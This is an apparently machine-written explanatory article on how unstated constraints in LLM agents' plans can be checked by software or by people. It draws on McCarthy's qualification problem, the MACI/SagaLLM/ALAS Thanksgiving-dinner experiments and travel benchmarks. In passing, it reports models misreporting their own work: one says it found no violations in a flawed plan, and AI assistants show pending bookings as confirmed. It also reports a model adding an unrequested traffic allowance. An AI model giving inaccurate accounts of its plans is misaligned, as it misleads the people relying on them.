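# Checking the unstated constraints in plans written by language models: what software can verify and what needs a person

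## What is an implicit constraint, and what does it mean to verify one?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own, such as answers, computer code and plans. An agent is a language model that can also act through tools, such as searches, databases and calendars. Agents now run everyday errands. For The Indian Express article *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a reviewer told two agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, to get a table at a twelve-seat restaurant in Oakland, California, where other diners took every free slot immediately. Both failed repeatedly before dots got a table for late November.

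A booking like that is a small plan. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in his glossary *A Lot of Concepts* that planning is usually the problem of finding a finite sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. A constraint is a condition the plan must meet, such as a table that seats everyone or a train that arrives before the show starts. People who ask for a plan state a few constraints and leave out the rest, because another person would fill them in. An agent has to fill them in too, and someone then has to check whether it filled in the right ones.

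### Explicit, implicit and derived constraints

An explicit constraint is a condition the user stated, and an implicit constraint is one that nobody stated but that an acceptable plan must still meet. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a test of agents on unstated requirements, gives the example of a user who wants old documents deleted to free up space. The user does not want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. An agent that deletes the largest old files follows the instruction as written but may destroy work that nobody can recover.

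The best of the 16 models in their test met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Models probably fail less often on ordinary requests, since the two researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. But the result shows that the problem was still common among strong models in early 2026.

Chang (2025), in *MACI*, a planning system made of many cooperating agents, writes the whole set of constraints as

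$$C = C_E \cup C_I \cup C_D$$

where ∪ means that C contains everything in any of the three sets. C_E holds the explicit constraints from the task description. C_I holds the implicit constraints that "common sense agents" identify. C_D holds derived constraints, which arise from the interactions between agents.

Chang gives no worked example of a derived constraint, so this one is invented. Suppose one agent books a dinner for 7 p.m. and another hires a minibus that takes forty minutes to get there from the office. Everyone must now leave by 6.20, a deadline that follows from the two choices together and changes if either of them changes. Nobody stated it, so it is also an implicit constraint in the broad sense, though Chang's notation separates it from other implicit constraints by its origin.

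By definition, C_I contains only the implicit constraints that some agent identified. If no agent thinks of a constraint, it is missing from C_I and so from C, however much it matters. C is therefore a constraint list, meaning the set of constraints that a model or a person has written down before or during planning. This list can differ from the set of conditions that the plan has to meet.

Constraints also differ in what makes them true. A world constraint comes from facts outside the people involved, such as a travel time or an opening hour. A user constraint comes from the preferences, relationships or abilities of the people the plan affects. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a test built on 307 household tasks, illustrates both with the task of getting wrinkles out of a suit. Having no iron at home is a world constraint, while a worry about tools that generate high heat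 is a user constraint. Either one rules out ironing the suit at home, but borrowing a neighbour's iron would solve only the first.

The distinction between world constraints and user constraints only roughly matches the distinction between what software can check and what needs a person. For example, the contents of a particular family's cupboard are a fact about the world, but no public database records them. A user's food allergy may well be listed in a booking profile that an agent can open.

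### Three checks on one dinner

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to book somewhere for Samira's birthday on Thursday at seven, for a group of eight, at no more than £40 a head. The agent searches the office's old emails, writes down five constraints and books a vegetarian wine bar.

| Constraint on the list | Kind | Does the booking satisfy it? | Is the constraint right? |
|---|---|---|---|
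| Thursday at 7 p.m. | Explicit | Yes | Yes |
| Seats for eight | Explicit | Yes | No: the organiser forgot to count Samira |
| At most £40 a head | Explicit | Yes | Yes |
| Open on Thursday evening | Implicit, world | Yes | Yes |
| No meat on the menu | Implicit, user | Yes | No: the vegetarian lunch that Samira once ordered was for a visitor |

A plan check establishes whether the plan satisfies a listed constraint, and the wine bar passes all five. A truth check establishes whether a listed constraint is real and has the right value, and two of the five fail. The rule about meat is a false constraint, which means the model applies it although it does not hold in this case. Because of this rule, the model excluded every steakhouse in town from the search, perhaps including Samira's favourite.

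The list is also missing a constraint. Samira stopped drinking in the spring and has told two colleagues, neither of whom is the organiser. Finding that gap takes a completeness check, which establishes whether the list leaves out a constraint that matters. The agent has made a silent omission, which means that it left out such a constraint and its confirmation message doesn't indicate that anything is missing. The plan passed every plan check, but nine people turn up at a table for eight, in a bar that the guest of honour would rather have avoided.

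C is still the constraint list, and R is the set of conditions that an acceptable plan must actually meet.

- The plan check passes if the plan satisfies everything in C.
- The truth check passes if everything in C is also in R.
- The completeness check passes if everything in R is also in C.

A plan is acceptable when it satisfies everything in R. If the list is complete, any plan that passes every plan check is acceptable. If the list omits a constraint in R, a plan may still satisfy that constraint, but only by luck. False constraints reduce the choice of plans, sometimes to none, but do not make a plan unacceptable. A wrong value can have the effects of both a missing constraint and a false one, because the listed value does not hold and the correct value is not listed.

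The same thing happens outside invented examples. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) repeats a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. That booking passes its plan check if the list contains only "a hotel in Naples". Engadget also notes that AI assistants can show a booking as confirmed while it is still pending, so the plan check itself can be wrong.

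A plan check often needs only the plan and the list. A truth check needs a source outside the list, such as the restaurant's website, a phone call or Samira. A completeness check is harder to begin because there is no entry to look up, so whoever does it has to think of the missing constraint first.

It is also difficult to check whether an implicit constraint is true, because there may be no statement to confirm or correct, as there is with the organiser's "eight of us". Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts review each draft scenario, partly to make sure that its hidden requirement was a shared expectation and not a quirk of its author, and kept only the scenarios that were unanimously approved. Expert agreement is a sensible standard for "do not delete my only copy", but it cannot establish a fact about one person, such as whether Samira eats meat.

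### Why no list is complete

*Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) argues that no list of practical length can include every condition an ordinary action needs to succeed, so a more careful agent could write a longer list but not a complete one. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional" ones.

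McCarthy develops the point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and if the missionaries are ever outnumbered on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. He imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. Each repair to the wording leaves room for another objection. If bridges are forbidden, the solver proposes a helicopter. If the intended solution is explained to him, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

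McCarthy's proposed remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to a conclusion. Let A be the known facts, let P(x) mean "x prevents the crossing", and let Φ be any candidate collection of obstacles. The rule is

$$\big[A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x))\big] \rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

The formula means that if the facts still hold when Φ replaces P, and everything in Φ is an obstacle, then Φ contains all the obstacles. If the facts imply no obstacles, Φ can be empty, and the planner concludes that nothing prevents the crossing. If we add the fact that the boat leaks, that conclusion no longer follows. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion.

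This gets the missionaries across, but McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if the planner took all the relevant facts into account. The rule has the planner assume that the list is complete and provides no way to check, so he treats the result as a conjecture. A program that has made a plan this way can carry it out at once or, more cautiously, look for further facts that might change it. When only people know those facts, looking for them requires elicitation, which is getting people to reveal constraints they have not stated.

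The qualification problem is an observation about ordinary actions, not a theorem, and most of the conditions missing from a plan to book a dinner can safely be left out, like the sea monster. McCarthy's glossary gives a more everyday example. A passenger needs a ticket to board a commercial flight, and that condition is easy to write down. The passenger also needs to be wearing clothes, but that condition is better left unwritten unless it comes up. A useful list needs only the conditions that might plausibly fail in the case at hand, which is a reasonable reading of "a constraint that matters".

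Someone has to know the particular case to say which unstated conditions matter. According to *A Lot of Concepts*, many real situations set no limit in advance on which facts are relevant. For example, clothes become relevant to a dinner plan if the restaurant has a dress code.

Listing every possible constraint does not work either. *ProRAC* (2025), which presents a method for tracking the effects of actions with language models, reports two kinds of error that it links to the qualification problem. A model sometimes failed to recognise that all of an action's preconditions already held, and sometimes invented preconditions that led it to treat a possible action as impossible. A planner that tries to list everything will presumably produce more of these false constraints.

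McCarthy also points out that in a puzzle, by convention, nothing exists beyond what the text mentions or what follows from it and common sense. Someone who met six real people on a riverbank could only treat this as a hypothesis. Tests of planning agents are puzzles in this sense. Liu and colleagues give each household task a hidden set of constraints, on average about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints at the middle level of difficulty, and reveal a constraint only when the agent proposes a plan that violates it. They can tell whether a plan violates anything in R because they fixed R beforehand. Nobody has such a list for Samira's birthday. Samira herself might not think of the stairs up to the dining room until she remembers that one of her guests uses a wheelchair.

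### Two meanings of "common sense"

Researchers often call implicit constraints "common sense", a phrase that covers both physical facts and customs. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of trip planning, distinguishes the needs that a user states from "commonsense constraints" that a plan should respect without instruction. Its examples include the physical fact that people cannot teleport between cities and the custom of not visiting the same restaurant twice on one trip. A family whose toddler will eat in only one café would want to break that custom.

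Other classifications are just as broad. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists physical common sense (dropped objects fall) and temporal common sense (travelling abroad takes longer than going for a walk) among the main categories, and its list of test sets also includes social common sense.

How a constraint can be checked for truth depends on whether it rests on a fact or a preference. Anyone with a map can confirm that two cities are 300 miles apart. But households differ on whether to expect a guest to help in the kitchen, and even wide agreement among strangers does not establish what a particular guest would want.

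## How does a family dinner plan divide the checks between software and people?

In January 2025 Chang tested MACI on planning a Thanksgiving dinner for an invented family near Boston. A language model listed the constraints that the problem left unstated, and Chang then divided the checks between software agents and people. SagaLLM (March 2025) and ALAS (May 2025) were later tested on the same dinner and constraints.

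### The dinner

Sarah, the mother, is serving dinner at home at 6 p.m. James, the father, lands at Boston's Logan airport at 1:00 from San Francisco and has to rent a car. Emily, the sister, lands at 2:30 from Chicago. She doesn't drive, and someone in the family has to pick her up. Michael, the brother, is driving up from New York and should reach the house at 3:00. Grandma is healthy but needs a ride from her home in the suburbs.

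The airport is an hour from both the house and Grandma's, which are half an hour apart. The turkey needs four hours in the oven, with someone in the house the whole time, and the side dishes take two hours to prepare. Chang asked when cooking should start, who should pick up Emily and when, and who should pick up Grandma and when.

A person can easily solve this problem by hand. The turkey has to go in the oven by 2:00, so someone must stay home from then until 6:00. Sarah is the only one home at 2:00, which leaves the driving to James and Michael.

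Chang first tried OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and both made mistakes. GPT-4o's plan had Michael leave for Grandma's at 5:00 and return with her at 5:30, although the round trip takes an hour. DeepSeek's plan had James help Sarah put the turkey in the oven at 2:00, when he was still at the airport.

Chang also faulted both models for ignoring the time people spend claiming luggage and renting cars. The timetables only partly support this criticism. Both leave an hour between James's landing and his having a car, which is about what a careful person would allow. The omission is clearer with Emily, because GPT-4o has James pick her up at 2:30, the minute her plane lands.

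### Seventeen constraints and fifteen checks

MACI's meta-planner first works out which roles the dinner needs (a cook, two drivers and someone to watch the oven) and how they depend on each other, then assigns agents to monitor them. Anthropic's model Claude, acting as the common sense agent, read the problem and listed 17 implicit constraints in four groups.

| Group | Implicit constraints on Claude's list |
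|---|---|
| Physical processing times | Luggage claim (30 minutes); car rental (30 minutes); holiday traffic; winter weather |
| Human factors | Driver fatigue after long trips; getting ready to cook; limits on multitasking; delays when switching tasks; rest periods |
| Resources | Seats in each car; oven temperature; kitchen workspace; coordination of shared resources |
| Social considerations | Personal preferences about interactions; family dynamics; guests' comfort after travelling; the host's own preparation |

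Only the luggage claim and the car rental include a value. The other 15 entries are closer to headings. For example, nobody can test a timetable against "family dynamics" until someone says which relatives are involved and what the trouble is.

Chang then set out how to verify the constraints, with nine items for agents and six for people.

| Who checks | Subject | What they have to establish |
|---|---|---|
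| Agents | Airport | United Airlines' average luggage delivery time at Terminal B; the shuttle or walk from Terminal B to the rental car centre; past flight delays at Boston in November |
| Agents | Weather and traffic | The forecast for the day; past traffic on Thanksgiving; the effect on travel times |
| Agents | Cooking | Which tasks can run in parallel; which tasks compete for the same resources; which sequence of tasks decides when dinner is ready |
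| People | Family dynamics | How Grandma would like to travel; which relatives to pair on a task; who would be uncomfortable working together |
| People | Personal capabilities | How experienced each cook is; whether each driver is comfortable finding the way around the airport; who can do several things at once |

He splits the checks this way because agents can collect quantifiable data, while people supply social and personal knowledge. In the terms used so far, the agents mostly do the truth checks on world constraints, and people do those on user constraints.

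That division is a sensible start, but some items need both software and a person. For instance, the problem never mentions United Airlines or Terminal B. An agent could look up United's average correctly and still have the wrong figure, because James may be flying with another airline. It has to get the airline from James or his booking first. Similarly, which cooking tasks compete for space depends on how many ovens and burners Sarah has, which the problem doesn't give.

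In Chang's examples, people have to confirm that Grandma loves to have a grandson surprise her and that she and Sarah do not work together in the kitchen, since neither fact will be in a flight database. The planner also has to choose whom to ask. Confirming the surprise with Grandma would spoil it, so the planner would do better to ask Michael.

The 15 checks also do not match the 17 constraints Claude listed. No agent or person has to check driver fatigue, rest periods, seats in the cars or the oven temperature. The checks do cover past flight delays and cooking experience, which were not among Claude's constraints. Neither list of checks includes one for completeness, so nobody has to look for constraints Claude forgot.

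### Six added lines

Chang next rewrote the problem with six new lines:

- Luggage pickup takes 30 minutes after landing.
- Renting a car takes 30 minutes.
- One person can prepare the turkey and the side dishes at the same time.
- Grandma prefers Michael to pick her up, provided that this does not delay dinner.
- Grandma and Sarah prefer not to cook together.
- The plan does not take traffic congestion into account.

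These lines do not appear to be what the agents and the family reported back. Chang describes no query to an airline, an airport or a traffic service, and neither do the later papers' accounts of the dinner. They also mention no interviews, and the family was invented, so there was nobody to interview. The two durations are the same ones Claude had put on its list before any verification. Half an hour may be about right for luggage at Logan, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

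The line about cooking stipulates who can do several things at once, a question Chang had assigned to people. The last line of the enriched problem removes holiday traffic as a constraint on the planner, although it was on Claude's list and on the agents' list of things to look up.

By a generous count, 11 of Claude's 17 constraints, including driver fatigue, have no counterpart in the six lines. MACI's workflow specification does require drivers to be adequately rested, and it assigns an agent to issue fatigue warnings. But Chang gives no figure for adequate rest, so a timetable cannot clearly fail the requirement.

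### Three feasible plans and a tired driver

With the enriched problem, all three models that Chang tested produced a feasible plan within two or three attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Who collects Emily | Who collects Grandma | Everyone home | Michael's rest after New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 | James, who waits at the airport | Michael | 4:00 | None |
| Claude | 2 | James, who drives home first and then back | Michael | 5:30 | 90 minutes |
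| GPT-4o | 3 | Michael | Michael, on a separate trip | 6:00 | None |

Chang rated DeepSeek's plan the best because it avoids needless driving and balances the work, but it has Michael leave for Grandma's at 3:00, the same time he arrives from New York. Claude's plan lost marks for sending James home and back to the airport, but it is the only one of the three that gives Michael time to rest.

DeepSeek's plan could easily have included a break. Michael could rest for an hour, leave at 4:00 and have Grandma at the house by 5:00, an hour before dinner. The plan has no such break because nothing in the problem required one. Listing a constraint does not ensure that a plan meets it unless the constraint is in a form that the planner must satisfy.

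It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the added constraints, because Chang changed several other things at the same time. Chang marked each travel time as one-way, which might by itself have prevented GPT-4o's mistake about the trip to Grandma's. Chang also stated that the side dishes can be prepared while the turkey cooks, warned that the plan fails if it breaks any dependency, and asked the model to account for each person's idle time.

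The models also had more than one attempt, and Chang acknowledges that the feedback loop for refining the workflow was manual, so a person was helping with corrections in a system meant to validate its own plans. Chang names the percentage of constraints satisfied as a measure of performance, but the dinner results consist of attempt counts and comments on each plan. Isolating the effect of the six-line constraint list would require running the same models with and without it and changing nothing else. None of the three papers reports such a test for the dinner.

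### What half an hour for luggage does

If James's flight is on time, a plan that leaves out the luggage and rental allowances would still get everyone to dinner. He has his car by 2:00 and could be home at 3:00, which is the earliest Emily can leave the airport.

Chang then moved James's landing from 1:00 to 4:00. Let L be the time for luggage, R the time for the rental car and D the drive. James gets home at

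$$t_{\text{home}} = t_{\text{landing}} + L + R + D$$

With 30 minutes for luggage, 30 for the car and 60 for the drive, that is 6:00 exactly, the minute dinner is due.

| What the plan allows for | James gets home | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Drive only | 5:00 | 60 minutes |
| Drive and luggage | 5:30 | 30 minutes |
| Drive, luggage and rental | 6:00 | None |
| All of these, plus 30 minutes of traffic | 6:30 | Dinner is 30 minutes late |

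So a plan without the two allowances seems to have an hour to spare, but by Claude's figures it has none. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when Chang gave it the original problem along with the flight delay. It had James land at 4:00, finish renting the car at 4:30 and get home at 5:30. With the flight on time, it had allowed him a full hour between landing and finishing the rental. Chang flagged the unattended oven in that timetable but not the missing half hour. Checking the plan against the original problem would not catch it either, because the problem gives no duration for luggage or the rental.

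This is also the case where the agents' work would be useful. If luggage takes 40 minutes at Logan on the day of a holiday dinner or the day before, James will be late. An agent that learned this at 10 a.m. would give the family most of the day to rearrange things.

A person should also check why James needs to rent a car. If he needs it only to get home, someone already at the airport could drive him, and he would be home at 5:30. If he needs it for the rest of his stay, he still has to rent it. The reason isn't in the problem, but James could give it in one text message.

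Given the delay and the enriched problem, DeepSeek and Claude each found a feasible plan by the third attempt, but GPT-4o did not. Its plan put the turkey in the oven too late for a 6:00 dinner and allowed only 30 minutes for James's hour-long drive home. When asked to identify the violations, it found none, and Chang could make no further progress with it.

DeepSeek's plan has Michael drive from New York to the airport to meet Emily, without stopping at home. Chang called this smart and noted that MACI's common sense component should have suggested it but didn't. The idea is good, but it depends on the travel time from New York to Logan, which the problem does not give. DeepSeek's timetable has Michael leave at 10:00 for a four-hour drive and arrive at 3:00, which leaves an hour unaccounted for. A map service could check the drive time. The timetable also gives him no scheduled break before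 5:00, by which time he has driven Emily home and fetched Grandma.

Claude's first feasible plan was no easier on Michael, who had to drive for three more hours after he reached the house. Chang then asked for an alternative because Michael might be severely tired. Claude's second plan lets him rest until 4:30 and has James collect Emily in the rental car, but she has to wait two hours at the airport. Claude had listed driver fatigue at the outset, but it changed its plan to account for it only after a person raised it again. Michael and Emily should decide whether his rest is worth her two-hour wait.

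People also make errors when they write constraints down. Chang has the family learn of the delay at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time, supposedly when James's plane should have left San Francisco, three hours before it was due in Boston at 1:00 p.m. A nonstop flight between the two cities takes more than five hours, so the plane would have left before 8:00 a.m. Eastern time. The mistake does no harm here, since the real schedule would give the family more warning, but an agent with a flight database could correct this kind of error in seconds.

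### Who decides about traffic?

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) tested newer models on the dinner plan. SagaLLM borrows from databases the idea of pairing each step with an action that reverses it, so that a failure halfway through a plan does not leave, say, a hotel booking without a flight. The models again overlooked the luggage at first, and a common sense agent added 30 minutes each for James and Emily.

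In this version, James tells the family at 1:00 that he will land at 4:00. Claude 3.7's plan broke four stated constraints. It had Sarah leave the oven unattended at 2:30, allowed half an hour for the hour-long airport trip, gave the side dishes 90 minutes and moved dinner to 6:30. Each constraint has a time or a rule attached, so a simple software check would have caught all four errors.

OpenAI's GPT-o1 kept to all the constraints, but at the last step it added an unrequested 30 minutes to James's drive home in case of traffic. Chang and Geng do not calculate the effect, but with MACI's allowances for luggage and the rental car, the extra time would bring James home at 6:30, half an hour late for dinner.

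They liked that the model applied common sense, but worried that a model might add its own opinions "at unpredictable stages in unpredictable ways". They would therefore prefer a person to check that the common sense is widely shared, particularly among people who live around Boston.

This seems to conflict with MACI, where agents were supposed to look up past Thanksgiving traffic. Splitting the question in two mostly resolves the disagreement. How long the drive from Logan takes at 5 p.m. on Thanksgiving is a world constraint, and traffic records are probably a better guide to it than local residents' impressions. The family decides how much risk of a late dinner to accept. Some hosts would rather move dinner to 6:30 in advance, and others would start without James.

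GPT-o1 may also not have been wrong to allow 30 minutes for traffic. In MACI's enriched problem the allowance would be a false constraint, since the last line added is an instruction to ignore congestion. SagaLLM's statement of the problem has no such instruction, and Chang and Geng introduce the dinner as one that may involve traffic delays. No data supported either the 30 minutes or the assumption of an empty road. GPT-o1 did give traffic as its reason, so Sarah could see the allowance and remove it. She would have had no such chance to correct a plan that silently omitted time for luggage.

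### The same lists again, with a turkey problem

*ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025) reuses the lists almost word for word. Its system records where each person is and what they have done, and is designed to repair only the part of a plan that a disruption affects. The 17 constraints again come from Claude, but advice on baking the turkey replaces "multi-tasking limitations". This advice includes having the turkey ready 30 minutes before the meal. The enriched problem has a new seventh line, which refers to a recipe and baking instructions but does not mention the 30 minutes.

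For a 6:00 dinner, that advice means the turkey must go into the oven at 1:30 and be ready at 5:30. ALAS's plan for the delayed flight starts the turkey at 2:00, so it comes out at 6:00. Chang and Gerng count this plan as feasible. As with Michael's fatigue, the constraint was on the list but the plan left it out, and no later check compared the plan with the list.

ALAS did well on the stated constraints, finding a feasible plan in all ten runs both with and without the delay. After the delay, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 each failed in seven of ten runs. They put Emily in a taxi, collected Grandma too late or missed the 6:00 deadline. One failed timetable ends with an incorrect note that Grandma cannot join the dinner under the constraints, though ALAS had found a way to fetch her.

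Both DeepSeek and Claude had recovered from the same delay in MACI, probably because MACI allowed several attempts with a person involved, though the Claude version and the wording of the problem may also have differed. Seven failures in ten is a better guide to how those models performed alone than a single success on the third try.

We still can't tell from the comparison what the constraint list contributed. In their main account, Chang and Gerng give every method the plain problem, and only ALAS adds its workflow and common sense allowances. If so, we can't separate the list's effect from the effects of ALAS's memory and separate validator. But in their appendix, they describe the on-time test as using the enriched problem for the other models as well as for ALAS. In that case, most of those models had the list and still struggled, which would suggest that ALAS's advantage came from something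 else.

The accounts of Michael's route also conflict. Chang and Gerng credit ALAS with the idea to send him directly to the airport and write that the other models overlooked it, although in MACI the idea came from DeepSeek. They also say he drives straight from the airport to Grandma's, which would save half an hour, but in the timetable he takes Emily home first.

### The dinner as a standard test

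In *REALM-Bench*, Geng and Chang (2025) turned the dinner into two of eleven standard planning problems, one with the flights on time and one with James's delay. They propose scoring plans on the quality of the initial plan, coordination, adaptation to disruptions, resource use and satisfaction of constraints.

Their statement of the dinner problem leaves out all six of MACI's added lines. It says James must rent a car, but it doesn't say how long the rental takes or mention luggage. So a plan in which he lands at 4:00 and walks through the front door at 5:00 breaks no stated constraint. A system could score perfectly on constraint satisfaction and still make the mistake that prompted Chang to add a common sense agent.

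elizaOS, an open-source project for building agents, has an independent version of the test with the same limitation. It scores a plan by how many of the listed guests and cooking tasks the plan covers and whether it meets the deadlines. According to its documentation, the dinner has no reference solution to compare a plan with.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these experiments, so the failure rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. A current model would presumably get the driving times right, but it still could not determine from the problem whether Michael is too tired to go out again.

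Newer scores for the dinner problem are harder to find. The worked results in Geng and Chang's paper, revised in August 2025, are for a ride-sharing problem, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both planned routes totalling 123 km when 87 km was enough. elizaOS publishes headline scores only for a factory scheduling problem and refers readers to the leaderboard in the original project's repository for the others. It removed an earlier table that it describes as fabricated, which listed results for GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models.

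## Which constraints can software check, and how does it do so?

Software can check a constraint when a data source holds the relevant facts, the agent can reach that source, and a program can compute whether the plan complies. James's drive home from the airport meets all three conditions. A map service has the travel time, an agent can query it, and a program can compare two clock times.

Other parts of the Thanksgiving dinner each fail one condition. Probably no database records how many burners Sarah has. James's booking lists his airline, but an agent can't read it without access to his email. A program couldn't compute whether Grandma and Sarah want to cook another meal together, even from a complete record of every meal they have cooked together.

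The first two obstacles are often easy to remove, since Sarah can type in a number and James can share his inbox. The third is harder because someone first has to define what satisfies the constraint.

### Looking up a value

The simplest way for software to check a constraint is to run a query. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on travel and shopping, provides nine travel tools. One returns an attraction's opening hours and recommended length of visit, and another lists trains with their prices and remaining seats.

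To check whether a traveller can get from a hotel to a museum in time, the agent gets the coordinates of both places from one tool and passes them to a second, which returns the distance, cost and travel time. The agent then compares the travel time with the gap in its timetable. In a sample plan for Nanjing, the drive from the hotel to the city wall is 7.8 km and takes 12 minutes.

Each of these steps is trivial, but planning a trip takes many of them. GPT-5.2, the best model in the original test, made about 224 tool calls per trip, and agents sometimes failed to make the query that would have exposed a problem.

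None of the nine tools gives the time needed to collect luggage, the constraint that caused trouble at Thanksgiving. Instead, the agent's instructions recommend allowing at least 30 to 45 minutes after a flight to leave the plane and collect bags. An agent in this test therefore doesn't have to think of luggage itself, but it can't look up how long luggage takes at a particular airport.

### Running a rule over the plan

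Once the values are available, a short piece of code can test the plan against them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, a test set in five European cities, write the rule for two consecutive activities as

$$s_j \ge f_i + \tau_{ij} + \delta_j$$

Here f_i is the time the first activity finishes, τ_ij is the travel time between the two places, δ_j is the time needed on arrival for queues and ticket checks, and s_j is the time the second activity starts. Suppose lunch ends at 1:15, the museum is 20 minutes away and the security queue takes 30 minutes. The visit can't start before 2:05, so a plan with a 2:00 ticket fails.

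TravelPlanner applies rules of this kind to constraints that the user never mentions. Xie and colleagues coded eight of them:

| "Commonsense" constraint | What the plan must do |
|---|---|
| Within sandbox | Use only flights, hotels and other items that exist in the test's database |
| Complete information | Leave out nothing essential, such as a place to sleep |
| Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city or cities |
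| Reasonable city route | Change cities in a sensible order |
| Diverse restaurants | Never repeat a restaurant |
| Diverse attractions | Never repeat an attraction |
| Non-conflicting transport | Avoid combinations such as driving one's own car and flying |
| Minimum nights | Stay at least as long as each accommodation requires |

Software can check these constraints because Xie and colleagues identified them and defined what "reasonable" means in code. The scripts only check whether each new plan follows the rules. The researchers decided in advance which constraints were real and which belonged on the list, and those decisions apply to every traveller. A plan fails if it keeps sending a family to the same café, even if their toddler will eat nowhere else. A plan that leaves no time to collect luggage can pass, because none of the eight rules covers that.

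The code may also be looser than the constraint it represents. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents plan trips from web pages, illustrates its budget check with a limit of $2,000. The sample code accepts any total up to 1.5 times the limit, so a $2,900 trip would pass.

Most of these scripts cannot parse ordinary prose either, so Zhang and colleagues first have a language model convert each itinerary into a fixed format. A mistake in the conversion could make the script fail a good plan or pass a bad one.

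### Handing the constraints to a solver

Unlike a coded rule, which can only accept or reject an existing plan, a solver can also find one. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), Hao, Zhang and colleagues had a language model translate travel requests into code for Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver.

A satisfiability problem is the question of whether a set of statements can all be true together. "Ann flies or drives" and "Ann does not fly" can both be true if Ann drives. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends this to statements about things with rules of their own, such as numbers. For example, a trip can't cost both less than $500 and more than $600, but showing that takes arithmetic as well as logic. An SMT solver looks for a combination of statements that satisfies the logic, tests it against the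 arithmetic, and rules it out if the two conflict. It repeats this until it finds a combination that works or has shown that none exists.

One of Hao and colleagues' examples is a five-day trip to two cities. The traveller makes three journeys: out, between the cities and home. Let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the days of those journeys, counting the first day as day 0. The model's code amounts to

$$d_0 = 0, \qquad d_2 = 4, \qquad d_0 < d_1 < d_2$$

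The solver can choose 1, 2 or 3 for d₁. Suppose the only flight between the two cities leaves on day 3. Adding d₁ = 3 leaves one possible schedule. If the traveller also insists on reaching the second city by day 2, which adds d₁ ≤ 2, no schedule is possible. Z3 can then return an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold. The core would contain the flight and deadline constraints, so the traveller would know that changing the budget won't help.

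With Claude 3 Opus as the translator, this method produced valid plans for 93.9% of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. When GPT-4 planned directly, it scored 4.4%, even though it was given all the necessary information.

Hao and colleagues also tested their system on 39 impossible requests for international trips. The system used the solver's reasons why a request was impossible to suggest changes to simulated users, most of whom refused to give up one constraint, such as a non-stop flight. It reached a feasible plan within ten rounds in 78.6% of cases on average, compared with 25.2% without the solver. The solver can identify the conflict, but a person still has to decide which constraint to give up.

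Z3 is sound and complete for these problems, so any plan it returns satisfies the constraints, and it will find a plan if one exists. It may take a long time, however, and 1.3% of the requests exceeded Hao and colleagues' 30-minute limit.

The guarantee also covers only the constraints in the code. If the model leaves out the traveller's deadline, the solver will return a plan that meets every other constraint but may miss the deadline. Bad translations seem to have led more often to no plan than to a wrong one. With Mistral Large as the translator, the success rate fell to 67.8%, but 97% of the plans the system delivered were correct.

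This good record depends partly on people listing the constraints beforehand. The model worked from three handwritten examples, each dividing the constraints into nine subjects, such as destination cities and departure dates. Hao and colleagues added a few lines of description to the instructions to cover new kinds of constraint, such as a preferred airline. Model checking also depends on people listing the constraints, because it tests a plan against rules that users write.

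### TravelPlanner since 2024

When Xie and colleagues published the TravelPlanner benchmark, GPT-4 met every constraint in 0.6% of cases, and the other models they tested never did. In January 2025, *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* reported 99.9% on the benchmark's test requests without a formal solver. Its method, Mind Evolution, has Google's Gemini models draft many plans, then recombine and revise them. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, an evaluator written in code guides this process. The models could therefore keep revising until a plan passed.

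Models score much lower when they have to plan without that feedback. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* that even Kimi-K2.5, a leading Chinese model, succeeded on less than 15% of requests. They trained a far smaller model to reach 62.8%.

During training, the small model earned rewards for passing the same kinds of check that TravelPlanner uses for scoring. The share of its plans that met all the unstated commonsense constraints rose from 0.1% to 87.4%. Only 66.5% of its plans met all the user's stated requirements. The unstated constraints had become easier for it than the stated ones, probably because they are the same for every trip, so a model can learn them once.

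This kind of learning may not carry over well from one test to another. *Behavior2Trip* (August 2026) trained a model of similar size on a different set of trips. That model scored 9.0% on TravelPlanner, which still beat GPT-4.1's 1.5%. The two training methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose.

TravelPlanner is therefore close to solved for a system that can run the checks, or a good formal version of them, while it plans. It was still difficult in 2026 for an agent that has only the request and the search tools.

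### Harder tests in 2026

DeepPlanning requires a schedule accurate to the minute. It has 120 trips, each in Chinese and English, and applies 21 coded commonsense checks and also checks the user's requests. In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, got 35.0% of plans fully correct. Its average commonsense score was 88.5%, but a single error, such as a visit to a closed museum or an overlap in the timetable, makes a plan incorrect.

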